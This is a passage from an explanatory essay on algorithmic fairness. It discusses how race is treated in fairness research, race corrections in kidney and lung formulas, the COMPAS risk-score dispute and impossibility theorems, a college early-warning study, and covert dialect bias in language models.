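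The 40% is not a measure of how many papers neglect history, because some papers at these conferences are about other subjects, and a paper can name a harmed group without explaining how the harm arose. The annotators also read only the abstract, introduction and closing sections of each paper, so they would have missed any historical discussion in the middle.

Kannan and co-authors used a mathematical model to study the later effects of affirmative action in college admissions, and stated that the model did not account for "past inequity". Birhane and colleagues called this "historyless" and objected to the assumption that past inequity is irrelevant to affirmative action. That reading is a little harsh, because saying that a model omits something does not imply that it is irrelevant. But affirmative action exists largely because of past inequity, so the omission is much more serious here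 than in a paper on faster training methods.

They also found that many papers used the COMPAS data to make predictions of reoffending fairer without asking how officials had collected the data or whether better predictions would help the people concerned. They name exceptions, including work by Fogliato and co-authors on bias in arrest records.

*Fairness Across Fields* compares 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the human sciences. All 45 reviews define fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results, while 23 of the 25 human-science papers define it as something shaped by history, power and inequality.

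The way the researchers chose the papers exaggerates this contrast. For the human-science sample, their search terms included "injustice" and "inequality", and one of their criteria admitted papers that criticise engineers' approaches to fairness. Such papers would probably stress power and history even if most lawyers and sociologists did not. The engineering sample consists only of reviews, which summarise definitions and have less room to discuss the setting of any one system.

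The difficulty the engineers' reviews report most often is that fairness depends on context, and several reviews say that statistical methods cannot address the root causes of discrimination. Yet most of the solutions they list adjust the data or the model. Hoffmann observed that researchers in the field know about the structural causes but leave them out of the analysis.

### Race as a fixed attribute

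Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness papers wrongly treat race as an attribute that each person simply has, like height. In their view, institutions produced racial categories and keep changing them. From 1790, US law reserved naturalisation for a "free white person", so immigrants went to court to argue that they were white. Late nineteenth-century censuses counted "quadroons", who had one Black grandparent, and "octoroons", who had one Black great-grandparent. Until 1960, census-takers generally decided a person's race, and since then people have stated it themselves.

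The race codes in the Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute may have a similar origin, though nobody could explain them to Hanna and colleagues. A 1977 federal directive told agencies to use five groups, including Hispanic. A 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity and let people choose more than one race. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the county's list, which counts Hispanic as a race, may go back to the 1977 directive. If so, hundreds of fairness papers have used a category that a federal office withdrew about two decades before the dispute began.

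A person's race can also mean how they describe themselves, which box they tick on a form, what strangers see, or what they think strangers see. These can differ, and each suits a different question. A study of police stops needs the race that an officer perceives, whereas a study of voting might need how people describe themselves.

A person's recorded race can even depend on the outcome under study. Hanna and colleagues cite surveys in which people who had been unemployed or in prison became more likely to identify with a darker group, while people whose incomes rose became more likely to identify with a lighter one. An analyst who treats race as fixed would then mistake part of the effect of imprisonment on recorded race for an effect of race on imprisonment.

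Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that a system that ignores race reproduces the inequality in its data, while a system that uses racial categories depends on labels that have carried unequal status from the start. They propose having an algorithm find groups from patterns of segregation instead. Hanna and colleagues reply that people would read the new groups as races anyway, and that groups based on housing might have little relevance to courts or schools.

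### Color-blindness and interchangeable groups

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, Watson-Daniels (2024) connects this silence to "color-blind racism," sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's term for explaining racial inequality without reference to race, for example by attributing it to individual choices or the market. Watson-Daniels argues that although cases of racial bias inspired much of fairness research, the field has stayed largely separate from scholarship on racism.

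Technical researchers have argued for more than a decade that deleting the race column does not make a model fair, because other columns reveal race. That is a good reply to the simplest version of this charge, but a model can use race and still be color-blind in Bonilla-Silva's sense. In the mortgage example, an analyst could equalise the error rates of Group 1 and Group 2 while assuming that Group 2's lower savings reflect its members' own choices.

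In *Identities Are Not Interchangeable* (2025), Angelina Wang objects to a related habit of measuring and correcting racism, sexism, ageism and discrimination against disabled people in the same way. The 12 papers with an unspecified group variable that Abdu and colleagues found are examples. The habit comes from mathematics, where a theorem about any two groups need only be proved once. Using the same approach for every group can mislead when groups relate to each other in different ways. Women and men mostly live in the same households and neighbourhoods, whereas American segregation separated Black and white families, so a postcode reveals much more about race than about sex. Wang does not ask for a separate method for every group and accepts that some tools can stay general.

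### Can a test change only a person's race?

The dispute about what race is affects many tests based on cause and effect. Under a US court ruling on job discrimination, quoted in the online magazine Phenomenal World (2019), a judge should ask whether the employer would have made the same decision if the worker had been of another race and everything else had been the same. Computer scientists have built similar questions into fairness measures. "Counterfactual fairness", for instance, requires a model to give a person the same prediction it would have given if they had belonged to another group.

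The standard illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men. They had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Two invented departments can reproduce these figures. Suppose mathematics admits 60% of its applicants and history 20%, regardless of sex:

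| | Apply to mathematics | Apply to history | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 600 | 400 | 360 + 80 = 440 |
| 1,000 women | 375 | 625 | 225 + 125 = 350 |

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose causal diagrams underlie most of this work, separates two routes from sex to admission. One is direct, and the other runs through the choice of department. To measure the direct effect, an analyst holds the department fixed and changes only the sex:

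P(admitted | do(man), do(mathematics)) − P(admitted | do(woman), do(mathematics)) = 0.60 − 0.60 = 0

Here "do" means that the analyst sets a value instead of merely observing it. By this test, the invented university does not discriminate.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object that the subtraction assumes modularity, which means that the analyst can alter one link in the diagram without changing how the others work. They argue that the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in that society, so sex is not a separate trait that causes an interest in mathematics.

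They compare this with being Catholic. Nobody could isolate the effect of Catholicism by subtracting the effects of Mass, the pope and belief in the Resurrection, because these are parts of the religion, not results of it. Similarly, an analyst who holds the department fixed removes part of what the test should examine.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that slavery, segregation and immigration law gave racial categories their meaning, so reducing race to skin colour or a name leaves out what makes racial discrimination a distinctive wrong. The article opens with a 2015 trial in which the federal government accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Latino drivers and lost. The government's expert had sent two observers to count the drivers who broke traffic laws and "looked" Hispanic. The judge excluded the study because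 the observers had no stated standard for who was Hispanic, though he implied that recognising a Black driver was straightforward.

In the mortgage example, an analyst switches an applicant's race but holds savings and postcode fixed. If the bank's formula doesn't use race, the score cannot change, so the bank automatically passes the fairness test, even if redlining caused the racial gap in savings.

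"Path-specific" causal methods avoid this result by letting the analyst decide which routes from race to the outcome are unfair, as a second essay in Phenomenal World (2019) explains. An analyst could mark the route from race through neighbourhood to savings as unfair and remove its effect too, which brings some of the history of housing into the calculation. Critics answer that these methods still treat race as a variable that can be switched at the top of the diagram. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, conclude that social categories often cannot be manipulated in this way.

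### The replies

The objection seems too broad, because it would also rule out experiments that clearly do detect discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In *Is race a cause?*, Marcellesi (2013) argues more generally that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming that race is a cause.

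Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, argues that the experimenters in the résumé study changed a signal from which employers infer race, not anyone's race itself. Changing the signal is enough to detect discrimination by an employer, and it does not require race to be a biological trait. Weinberger agrees with Kohler-Hausmann that the experiment cannot explain why the law protects people from racial discrimination in particular, because that explanation depends on history.

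*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) defends the stronger claim that race itself can be a cause. Its example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson and also because it is red, and these describe one cause at two levels of detail. Nobody can change the object from red to blue while keeping it crimson, but its redness still causes the pecking. It would be a mistake to put "red" and "crimson" in the same causal diagram as if they were separate things.

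In their account, race is like "red", and the details that make it up, such as appearance, ancestry and social position, are like "crimson". To change race is to change enough of these details. The résumé study then measures the effect of race if the following holds:

P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2))

The equation is an assumption that can fail. If an employer interprets "Howard University", a historically Black institution, differently on Greg's résumé than on Jamal's, swapping the name also changes what the rest of the résumé conveys. Mossé and colleagues accept that researchers must state what they think race consists of, and that different views lead to different conclusions about whether discrimination occurred.

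Under this reply, the causal tests remain usable, but much of the critics' argument still stands. An analyst must say what race is before running the test properly, and most of the papers that Abdu and colleagues read did not justify even their list of races. The résumé study also does not cover a harder case, in which a decision is based on something correlated with race, such as a postcode. Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when such a decision counts as based on race. Hu thinks that a theory of how society constructs race can settle this, but that separating causal effects cannot.

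### Race in kidney and lung formulas

In medicine, formulas for estimating kidney function included a racial category for decades. Kidneys remove a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so doctors use the level that remains to estimate how well the kidneys filter. In 1999, researchers published a formula based on a study of 1,628 patients with kidney disease. Black patients in the study had more creatinine, on average, than other patients whose kidneys filtered equally well. The researchers suggested that this was because Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine. Their formula raised the estimate for every Black patient by 18%, and a 2009 successor raised it by 16%.

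The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the US, adults can generally start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated filtration falls to 20 millilitres a minute. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would get 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 under the 2009 formula and have to wait until their kidneys got worse.

In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race. Inker and co-authors, who developed it, reported the typical errors in millilitres a minute:

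| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The gap between the groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5, so a fairness measure that required equal errors would favour the formula with race. The argument for the new formula therefore rests not only on accuracy but also on the fact that it no longer delays care for Black patients because of a group average that nobody had properly explained. Inker and co-authors also found that measuring cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, reduces the errors, which suggests that race was partly standing in for a missing measurement.

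From January 2023, US transplant hospitals had to find Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the waiting time they had lost. By mid-March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,300 people had received credit, averaging two years each, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

The adjustment for lungs is much older. Lundy Braun traces it in *Breathing Race into the Machine* (2014) to Samuel Cartwright, a physician in the slave-owning South. In the 1850s Cartwright reported that Black people's lungs held about 20% less air, and used this to defend slavery. After the Civil War, a large study of Union soldiers also found lower readings among Black men. Frederick Hoffman, the Prudential statistician, later cited it as evidence of racial inferiority. Manufacturers eventually built a correction into the machines that measure breathing.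 When a technician entered a patient's race as Black, the machine automatically lowered the expected result, typically by 10% to 15%.

Suppose a healthy white man of a certain age and height is expected to breathe out 4 litres. With a 15% correction, the expected amount for a similar Black man is 3.4 litres. If both breathe out 3 litres, the white man is at 75% of normal and the Black man at 88%, so only the white man would fall below an 80% cut-off for impairment. Poverty, dirty air and hard labour can all damage lungs, and with a lower standard for Black people, some of that damage would be counted as normal.

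In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended a single standard of lung function for all races. The following year, Diao and co-authors estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the change could raise yearly disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and cut those to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. The old and new standards predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well. The change could also harm Black patients whose lungs now appear weaker, because a surgeon may refuse to operate on them.

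These formulas show how people can keep using a category after forgetting where it came from. Each formula included a difference between groups but not its cause, and later users had little reason to ask what the cause was. Because doctors and medical researchers wrote the formulas, they are not evidence about the habits of computer scientists.

### Whose history?

The critics' own account of history is mostly American, relying on redlining, Jim Crow and US discrimination law. Hanna and colleagues discuss census undercounts in South Africa, but mainly follow the US census. Birhane and colleagues found that a paper on China's Social Credit System did not fit their annotation scheme. Abdu and colleagues found that the technical papers' categories also typically reflect American ideas of race.

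A researcher could therefore follow the critics' advice to learn the history of American housing and still misunderstand a system used elsewhere. *Fairness Across Fields* mentions Uber drivers in Rio de Janeiro who were killed after navigation software sent them through militia-controlled areas. The designers would not have learned of this danger from a standard fairness measure or from knowing about redlining.

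*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) examines the problem using 36 interviews. Sambasivan wrote it with co-authors including Ben Hutchinson, who had also co-written the history of test fairness. In India, caste, religion and tribe divide people at least as deeply as race does in the US, and a surname can reveal caste. About half the population was then offline, and many women shared a phone with relatives, so phone data might miss the poorest people altogether or attribute several people's activity to one user. India's constitution also allows quotas in education and public jobs for groups that the caste system oppressed, so a designer there could regard different thresholds for different groups as ordinary policy, while an American designer might regard them as legally dangerous.

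History has also shaped police records in India. A British colonial law of 1871 declared whole communities to be hereditary criminals. India repealed the law after independence, but many states replaced it with laws on "habitual offenders", and police have continued to suspect the same communities. A crime-prediction system trained on these records would need a correction for this history, which studies of Oakland could not provide.

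The Indian research supports the critics' general claim that designers need to know how local institutions created the groups in their data. It also shows that adding a caste column to an American fairness measure would not be enough. Sambasivan and co-authors warn that only adapting the models could be "window dressing", because the people who build them are so far removed from the communities the models affect.

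## What can a fairness measure not show?

Researchers developed most fairness measures in the United States. These measures may not suit India, and they also conflict with one another within the United States. In the best-known case, two measures led to opposite conclusions about the same defendants in Florida.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. COMPAS rates each defendant from 1 to 10. Northpointe, the company that sold it, labelled scores of 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". It counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor matters.

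| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica found that among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Among those who did have a new arrest, it had given low scores to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased, because its mistakes made Black defendants look more dangerous than they were and white defendants look less dangerous than they were.

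Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be arrested again, so it matters whether a given label means the same thing for everyone. In the table, among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. COMPAS therefore came close to predictive parity, although its error rates differed widely between the two groups.

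Some critics thought a cut-off of 5 was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high rating. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported a problem in how ProPublica had put together the two-year data, so the exact figures call for some caution.

### Why both sides could be right

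A short calculation connects the two measures. Write p for a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who go on to have a new arrest. In a group of N people:

- pN people have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags TPR × pN of them.
- These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so the score flags TPR × pN / PPV people in total.
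- The remaining flags, TPR × pN × (1 − PPV) / PPV, are false alarms.
- (1 − p)N people have no new arrest. Dividing the false alarms by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a score has a true positive rate (TPR) and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the base rates of new arrest are 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people have a new arrest and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of all flags, so the score also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, the score correctly flags 180 people and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 0.17. TPR and PPV are the same for both groups, but people with no new arrest are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

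*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the Florida figures. When base rates differ between groups, a score with equal predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. If the predictive values stayed equal and the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the rate for white defendants, the score would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who are later arrested again, compared with the 28% that COMPAS missed.

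A court could instead set a different cut-off for each race and let the predictive values differ. The counts in the table imply that if Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, about 70% of flagged Black defendants would be arrested again, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. Chouldechova thinks unequal predictive values may sometimes be the better choice, and shows that even a small difference between them allows a wide range of error rates.

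How much unequal error rates matter depends on what a high score leads to. Suppose judges add a year to the sentence of anyone with a higher score. Among people who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would then serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants. If a higher score instead led to counselling or help finding work, the same gap would mean more help for Black defendants. The statistician Chouldechova makes the general point in the same paper that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

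### The theorem about scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result that needs no cut-off. They set three conditions: the score must be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not have it.

Call those two averages x and y. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

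p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, or y = p × (1 − x + y)

If two groups have different values of p but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only when 1 − x + y = 0. Then y = 0 and x = 1, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Darlington found the same two exceptions for test scores in 1971.

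Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only in cases close to one of the exceptions. The result applies to any method of estimating risk, including a parole board's judgment based on experience. They did not recommend one condition over the others.

### Where the base rates came from

Both proofs start from the base rates and leave out what caused them. Green and Hu think this history should be considered. They attribute the higher base rate among Black defendants to centuries of discrimination, including, in recent times, segregation, police brutality and badly underfunded social resources. On this view, using even a perfectly calibrated score punishes Black defendants for conditions that discrimination created.

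The mathematics leaves out why the two invented groups have different base rates, 0.5 and 0.3. Police may patrol the first group's streets more heavily and so make more arrests for the same conduct. The first group may have lost its factories and schools, so that more of its members turn to crime. Or long prison sentences may have left many of its members unable to find legal work. Each history calls for a different remedy, but any of them could produce a base rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.40, so someone with only the table could not tell which one occurred.

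Green and Hu assert these causes but do not estimate how much of the gap each explains. Part of the gap may also come from the arrest records, since arrests measure offending unevenly. Chouldechova warned that this could mislead anyone testing a score for fairness, and noted that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the national figures then available.

Green and Hu also object to the phrase "impossibility of fairness". The proofs rule out a perfect balance of three statistics, which is a much narrower claim. Green and Hu worry that engineers will conclude that any choice is as good as another, when the proofs show only that there are "no easy answers".

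Comparing groups also leaves out what each person is owed. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS mislabelled 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants. The gap is small by a measure of equal accuracy, but a defendant could reasonably object to a score that is wrong about a third of the time, even if it is wrong just as often for other groups.

Technical researchers can correctly reply that a judge has to rule on bail today, whatever caused the base rates, and that knowing the cause would not make the three statistics compatible. But equal base rates are one of the theorem's exceptions, so reforms that narrow the gap also reduce the conflict between the statistics. If the first group's base rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4, its false positive rate would fall from 0.40 to 0.27, with TPR and PPV unchanged. Green and Hu point out that a model fitted to older records would not reflect such an improvement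 and would keep giving people scores that are too high.

### Five abstraction errors

The five "traps" that Selbst and colleagues named all come from treating fairness as something a technology can have apart from its social setting. The examples here are invented:

- Framing trap: designers leave out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. An engineer equalises the error rates of a bail score but never checks whether judges follow it equally for both groups.
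- Portability trap: people move a tool to a setting it was not built for. A court jails defendants using a score designed to find people who need drug treatment.
- Formalism trap: a formula replaces a concept that also involves procedure and argument. A lender publishes equal error rates, but applicants cannot see or dispute the data about them.
- Ripple effect trap: designers overlook how a tool changes the institution that adopts it. Judges who receive a reoffending score start to care more about preventing crime and less about rehabilitation.
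- Solutionism trap: nobody asks whether the problem needs technology. A college buys a better model of who will drop out when it could have hired more advisers.

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) finds the framing trap in work that treats fairness and accuracy as opposites. Engineers usually measure accuracy by comparing predictions with recorded labels, which discrimination may have affected. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants would repay a loan, but because of redlining the records wrongly list 10 of them as defaulters. A model that approves exactly the 50 who would repay will appear only 90% accurate. A researcher who trusted the records would conclude that fairness had reduced accuracy by ten points, although the model made no mistakes.

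Cooper and Abrams acknowledge that their redlining example is simplified. The objection is also weaker where the labels are accurate. A bank with correct repayment records may really have to accept more defaults to equalize approval rates, and it is useful to know how many.

### Judging an unjust world by an ideal one

In 2020 Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argued that much fairness research follows a method that political philosophers call ideal theory. A researcher imagines a just world, identifies a feature it would have, such as equal approval rates, and treats any real-world departure from that feature as the injustice to remove. Charles Mills had already made a similar complaint about political philosophy, and his account of collective amnesia fits the critics' charge against fairness research.

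Fazelpour and Lipton see three problems with the method. A gap between the real and the ideal does not show how the injustice arose. Closing the gap directly may not help the people concerned. The ideal also does not specify who has a duty to act, since a perfectly just world would have no past wrongs to repair.

The mortgage example from the start shows how closing a gap can do harm. The bank approves 76% of Group 1 and 55% of Group 2. In a just world the two rates might well be equal, so the bank could approve 21 more people from Group 2. If it chose them at random from the 45 it had refused, about 19 of the 21 would default. The approval rates would match, but many more families in Group 2 would have lost their savings or their homes. Helping with deposits or lowering interest rates might do more good, but demographic parity compares only approval rates, so a bank that looked at nothing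 else would have no reason to consider these options.

This argument does not apply equally to every measure. Someone can compare error rates to find out which group bears more of a system's mistakes without assuming that a just world would have the same numbers.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested what happens when an institution tries to improve its fairness measures by adjusting a model's predictions. Many colleges buy "early warning systems", which predict which students will fail to finish a program so that advisers can contact them. The vendor usually keeps the model secret, so the college can change little except the predictions.

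The researchers had 168,550 first-semester student records from a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type and treated it as if they could not see how it worked. They applied six corrections from the fairness literature, adapting some where necessary, and measured the results on 42,138 records they had held back. In the table, "missed" students did not finish on time, but the model had predicted that they would succeed, so no adviser would have contacted them.

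| Correction | Expected to succeed: domestic, international | Struggling students missed: domestic, international |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76%, 92% | 44%, 56% |
| One new cut-off for everyone (GetFair) | 79%, 92% | 50%, 56% |
| A separate formula for each group (decoupled classifiers) | 76%, 92% | 44%, 56% |
| Change borderline predictions according to group (reject option) | 71%, 92% | 38%, 58% |
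| Change predictions with a high "bias score" (MBS) | 76%, 91% | 44%, 55% |
| Change predictions that a second model finds biased (bias mitigation) | 76%, 96% | 44%, 77% |
| Aim for the same share in each group (GBCP) | 47%, 44% | 16%, 9% |

Only the last method brought the shares of students expected to succeed close together, and it did so by flagging more than half of the students. The researchers estimate that each adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would then have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The method also flagged half of the international students who would have finished anyway. Decoupled classifiers changed no predictions in the comparison by residency.

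Two of the methods, reject option and bias mitigation, widened the gap between the groups. The researchers' versions of both treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for a larger share of them. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Students predicted to succeed would not be offered help, so the share of struggling international students whom advisers would miss rose from 56% to 77%.

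McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. Reject option now cut the gap in predicted success from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6, but it missed more struggling domestic students than the uncorrected model did. Bias mitigation changed nothing. The researchers add that a low predicted rate doesn't prove disadvantage either. To find out who was disadvantaged, the college would have to ask students and staff and look at the conditions that affect students' results.

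The results for gender explain the paper's title. Without correction, the model correctly identified 96.6% of the women who would succeed and 93.1% of the men. MBS nearly closed this gap, raising the figures to 99.8% and 99.5%, but it did so by predicting that nearly everyone would succeed. As a result, the share of struggling students whom advisers would miss rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" to describe cases where the numbers on a dashboard converge while students' burdens stay the same or get worse.

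The study covers one college and only simulates the restrictions in a vendor's contract. The researchers do not expect the exact error rates to hold elsewhere, and they could not study race, disability or income. The rule that equated small groups with disadvantaged ones was part of their implementations, and a careful engineer would check it before use. The study is good evidence that corrections can move errors from one group to another, and that a method can harm students when its users don't know who needs help. It is weaker evidence about researchers who can retrain a model or choose a new target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for hospitals.

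### Can an algorithm be fair on its own?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now doubts that an algorithm is the right kind of thing to call fair. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the question "Is this algorithm fair?" The question may be about the algorithm's statistics, which are only loosely connected to what happens to people. Or it may be about the whole decision process, including the officials, the rules and the appeals, in which case nobody can answer it by examining the algorithm. Using a statistic to answer the second question is a category error because it treats fairness as a property of the algorithm rather than of the whole process.

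If ProPublica had found equal error rates, as Narayanan imagines, courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they were only predicted to commit. People have long disputed whether that is ever just, and racial parity does not resolve the dispute. In a 2022 study that Narayanan cites, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of various crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk score could identify anyone dangerous enough to justify it. A survey about hypothetical choices cannot settle whether such detention is just, but it addresses that question, which comparisons between races leave out.

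A risk score's statistics are only loosely connected to its results. In Kentucky, for example, white defendants gained more than Black defendants after the state introduced risk scores for bail. Stevenson found that this was because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities, not because the score was more biased than the judges had been. Within any one county, release increased by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. An audit of the score alone would not have shown the statewide gap, because it came from the judges' decisions.

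Vendors of hiring software advertise that their screening tools have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool can predict job performance. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool found that the same video scored much higher with a bookshelf added to the background. A tool that gave out random scores could meet demographic parity perfectly without predicting job performance at all.

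Narayanan judges that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. The evidence is a set of well-chosen cases, and it doesn't include a count of the harms the movement prevented. Narayanan also concedes that it is hard to test the common claim that small fixes delay deeper reform.

### Measures as diagnostic tools

Narayanan and his coauthors give the best defence of fairness measures in their textbook, and they concede part of this argument. They treat a measure as a sign that something in the wider system may be discriminatory, and advise against using it as a constraint for engineers to satisfy. Changing a model to satisfy the measure does not by itself fix the problem in the wider system.

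Used this way, measures have exposed disparities that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Before ProPublica's investigation, the researcher Sarah Desmarais could find no substantial US studies of whether risk scores were racially biased. Afterward, researchers debated the question at length. Narayanan also lists a few cases in which an institution acted to address bias. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening program because of gender bias, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer areas. Public scrutiny and the threat of lawsuits were also necessary, but scrutiny is easier when people can point to a number, as the St George's case also showed.

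The impossibility results also support the defence, because a court that knows the mathematical identity behind them has to decide whether it cares more about false alarms or about risk labels that mean the same for everyone, and it can publish its decision. Judges who rely on intuition face the same conflict but don't have to acknowledge it. Chouldechova adds that statistical risk scores tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, so abandoning them could also do harm.

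This is a good answer to the fear that measures can only mislead. In the Ontario study, for example, the researchers found the misdirected corrections by comparing error rates across groups. The same answer also meets much of the formalism objection, provided officials leave the final judgement to people who can hear an argument. Using measures only for diagnosis also avoids most of Fazelpour and Lipton's criticism, because equal numbers are then not the goal.

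The defence does not answer Green and Hu's argument about base rates. A measure can show that two groups fare differently, but a historian, an economist or a local resident has to explain why. The defence also does not address harms that affect every group equally, such as detention on weak evidence or a hiring test that predicts nothing. Institutions also have reasons to misuse the diagnosis, because a vendor can sell a product more easily by reporting that it passed an audit than by explaining what the audit left out.

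Stating a value choice openly does not settle it either. In 2016 an investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that the share of Black residents whose neighbourhoods qualified was less than half the share of white residents. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan suspects that the company's data reflected segregation and unequal incomes, and considers the result unjust. But someone still had to decide how much of that inequality a delivery company should pay to correct. Narayanan would leave the decision to democratic politics, because researchers could write a fairness definition to support almost any answer.

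## Do language models repeat the problem?

A risk score gives each person a number, so an auditor can compare the numbers across groups. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text instead, so researchers have had to devise other tests for bias. Employers use language models to screen applicants, and housing companies use them to sort messages from tenants.

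### How a language model picks up a stereotype

In the first of two training stages, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. It assigns a probability to every word that could follow a passage. If insults often appear near a certain way of speaking on web pages, the model will give those insults a higher probability after similar speech, even where nobody mentions race.

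In the second stage, people rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This training on human feedback teaches the model to avoid offensive statements, but only the kinds that raters notice and mark down.

### Tweets in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) looked for associations that the second stage might miss. (Hofmann is not the 2019 critic Hoffmann or the Prudential statistician Hoffman.) The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and paired each with a translation into Standard American English. For example, they paired a tweet beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" with a translation beginning "I am so happy". They put each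 text into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probabilities that language models assigned to various adjectives as the next word.

For each adjective, they compared the two probabilities:

q = log P(adjective | African American English) − log P(adjective | Standard American English)

Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.0012 after the first text and 0.0010 after the second. Then q = log 1.2 = 0.18. A positive q means the model associates the word more strongly with African American English.

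The adjectives came from a series of surveys, starting in 1933, in which Americans picked from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models' associations with the dialect agreed most with the 1933 survey and less with each later one. In three of the older models, the top five adjectives included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", as they had in the surveys of 1933 and 1951. Yet when the researchers asked about African Americans openly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

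Hofmann and colleagues call the hidden associations more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans on record. The comparison is rough because the survey participants described a group, while the models completed sentences about the writers of informal tweets. But a general bias against non-standard writing does not explain the result, since the researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors.

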